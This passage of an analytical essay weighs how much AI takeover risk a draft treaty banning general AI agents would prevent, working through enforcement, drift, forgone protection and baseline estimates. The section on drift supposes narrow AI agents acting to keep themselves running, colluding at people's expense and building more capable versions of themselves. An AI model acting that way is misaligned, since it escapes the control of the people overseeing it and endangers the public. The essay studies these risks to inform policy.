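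This is why the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. But a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research, and a single discovery can greatly reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that tracking chips would achieve nothing.

A government could also build a secret facility or leave the agreement. Under the draft, a country that leaves would have to give a year's notice and surrender all its large chip clusters, but North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon, but that it becomes less likely to work as chips spread and algorithms improve.

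One successful violation might be enough for a takeover, so prevention depends on how long the ban has to hold. If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody gets away with building a dangerous general agent, the chance of going twenty years without one is 54%. Prevention could still be higher than 54%, because a forbidden agent might not cause a catastrophe, or might be built too late to cause one within the twenty years.

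A narrow-only regime would be harder to enforce than this treaty. The treaty lets people keep running old models, partly because nobody could stop them now that developers have released many models for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues also consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous.

In August 2025, they thought existing systems were probably too weak for this to matter much, but that is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list more recent AI feats, such as rewriting a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A ban on research into better chips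 and algorithms would slow this decline, but it wouldn't take capable agents away from people who had already downloaded them. The ban would therefore probably prevent a smaller fraction of misuse than of takeovers by systems not yet built.

### Drift and other added risks

Companies that mean to obey the ban would still profit from tools that do more with less supervision. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous AI, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in today's money. Genewein and colleagues note that once AI does most of a job, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too. Under a narrow-only regime, an employee who carries results from one narrow tool to the next would be an obvious bottleneck.

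According to Bengio and colleagues, frontier systems are generalists because learning systems benefit greatly from training on many domains, which lets them reason by analogy. A company that wants the best legal software therefore has a reason to train it on medicine, engineering and much else. The software may eventually stop being narrow even if nobody decided that it should.

Narrow systems might also combine without human help. Bengio and colleagues think that a narrow AI with no expertise in areas like persuasion and hacking couldn't escape human control by itself, however good it was at its own job. But if several narrow agents acted to keep themselves running, their skills might complement one another. They wouldn't need to be programmed to collude if each could get closer to its goal by cooperating at people's expense. A narrow agent might also find a way to create more capable versions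 of itself.

It is hard to say how likely these possibilities are. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, but their routes start from human-level general AI, which the ban would already forbid.

Drift can affect the calculation in two ways. If narrow tools combine into a general agent, which the ban forbids, failing to notice it lowers the prevention fraction. If the tools stay narrow but become more dangerous because money and talent have moved into them, the ban has added risk. In the example with a total risk of 10% and coverage of 70%, narrow AI and other permitted systems account for 3 percentage points. Increasing that by a third would add 1 point and lower the net reduction from 42% to 32%.

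Enforcement could also add risk. As a last resort, the draft treaty would allow countries to sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence. Its members would agree not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this, and it might have nuclear weapons.

Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that authoritarian rule is a greater danger without the agreement, because one to ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. If they are right, the agreement reduces the overall risk of authoritarian rule. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has less reason to accept the risk of abuse in exchange for that protection.

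### Protection given up

General AI might make other disasters less likely, for example by stopping epidemics early or helping governments avoid wars. A ban would prevent or at least delay that protection. A reader raised the same problem about the survey by Clarke and colleagues, giving the example of a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented.

Toby Ord roughly estimates the total risk at one in six. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of that, leaving about 6.7 points for everything else. Engineered pandemics make up 3.3 of those points (1 in 30), while natural pandemics add only 1 in 10,000, according to the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

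Suppose a ban covered all 10 points of risk from AI and prevented 60% of it, or 6 points. If general AI would otherwise have halved the risk from engineered pandemics, the ban would give up 1.7 points of protection, for a net gain of 4.3. General AI would have to eliminate about 90% of all the other risks to cancel the ban's benefit. That seems a lot to expect, especially since some of the pandemic risk may come from people using general agents, in which case the ban would reduce it.

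The answer is very different for someone who thinks AI is fairly safe. If the risk from AI were 0.1% and the other risks stayed the same, the ban would remove 0.06 percentage points of risk, and it would do more harm than good if general AI could have reduced the other risks by only about 1%. The answer also depends on how severe a harm must be to count. Ending natural pandemics would hardly change Ord's total, but it could save millions of lives.

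Narrow tools might provide much of the same protection. Bengio and colleagues note that narrow systems already surpass people at predicting protein structures and detecting cancer in medical images, and that they can outperform powerful general systems in their own domains. The draft treaty would encourage such work, including drug discovery and climate modelling.

More intelligence may also add little to an epidemic response. Bengio and colleagues describe an attack in which a hostile AI releases a virus and friendly AIs help people respond. Designing a vaccine might be quick, but developing, testing, manufacturing and distributing it could still take months or years, and many people could die in the meantime. They use the example to show that friendly superintelligence does not guarantee safety. It also suggests that banning general agents would remove less protection than one might think,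 although such agents could presumably help to organise trials and run factories.

The case for narrow tools is weaker for war, where the difficulty is often political, and for dangers that nobody has thought of. Ord gave unforeseen risks from human activity the same 1 in 30 chance as engineered pandemics. People have to recognise a problem before they can build a narrow tool for it. But general systems that only answer questions would remain legal, and they might help people spot such problems.

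A temporary ban may only postpone the risk. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until alignment research has a multi-year record of success, which could take decades. If governments lifted the ban before then, much of the 42% could come back.

### The baseline

The reduction in risk from a narrow-only regime depends on what would have happened without it, and most published estimates already assume some effort at safety. Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 15% chance of takeover by systems that people build, for example, allowed for realistic efforts to prevent one. He thought the chance would be more like 50% without any such effort, so by his numbers other safety efforts would already remove 35 of the 50 percentage points.

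A ban that prevented 60% of these takeovers would lower the risk by 30 percentage points in a world that made no other effort to prevent them, but by only 9 points in the world Christiano expected. Multiplying the 50% no-effort risk by the ban's effectiveness would credit the ban with work that engineers and regulators were going to do anyway.

Safety work may also shrink the proportion of risk that a ban removes, because developers who ignore safety research are the ones most likely to ignore a ban. Suppose these developers account for 6 points of risk with or without safety work, and the ban stops everyone else. The ban then removes 44 of 50 points (88%) without safety work, but only 9 of 15 (60%) with it.

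Christiano didn't think "no effort" was a fully coherent idea, since voluntary measures are hard to separate from government regulation. A company may also make its AI safer because it wants a good product. If nobody ever made any effort, he expected an eventual takeover to be perhaps 80% to 90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. His no-effort figure therefore depends on how long people go without making an effort.

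*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a wider range of estimates for takeover risk, from 7% under the most ambitious plan to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Preventing 60% of the risk would remove 45 percentage points if the risk is 75%, and about 4 if it is 7%. The most ambitious plan may already include some of what a ban would do, in which case adding the ban would remove even less.

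The baseline can also understate how much risk a ban would remove. A forecaster who thinks a ban is possible has presumably lowered their estimate to allow for it. Suppose their 10% assumes a one-in-five chance of a ban that removes 42% of the risk. Their estimate would be about 10.9% with no chance of a ban and 6.3% with a certain one. The ban would then remove 4.6 points, slightly more than the 4.2 points found by applying 42% to the published 10%.
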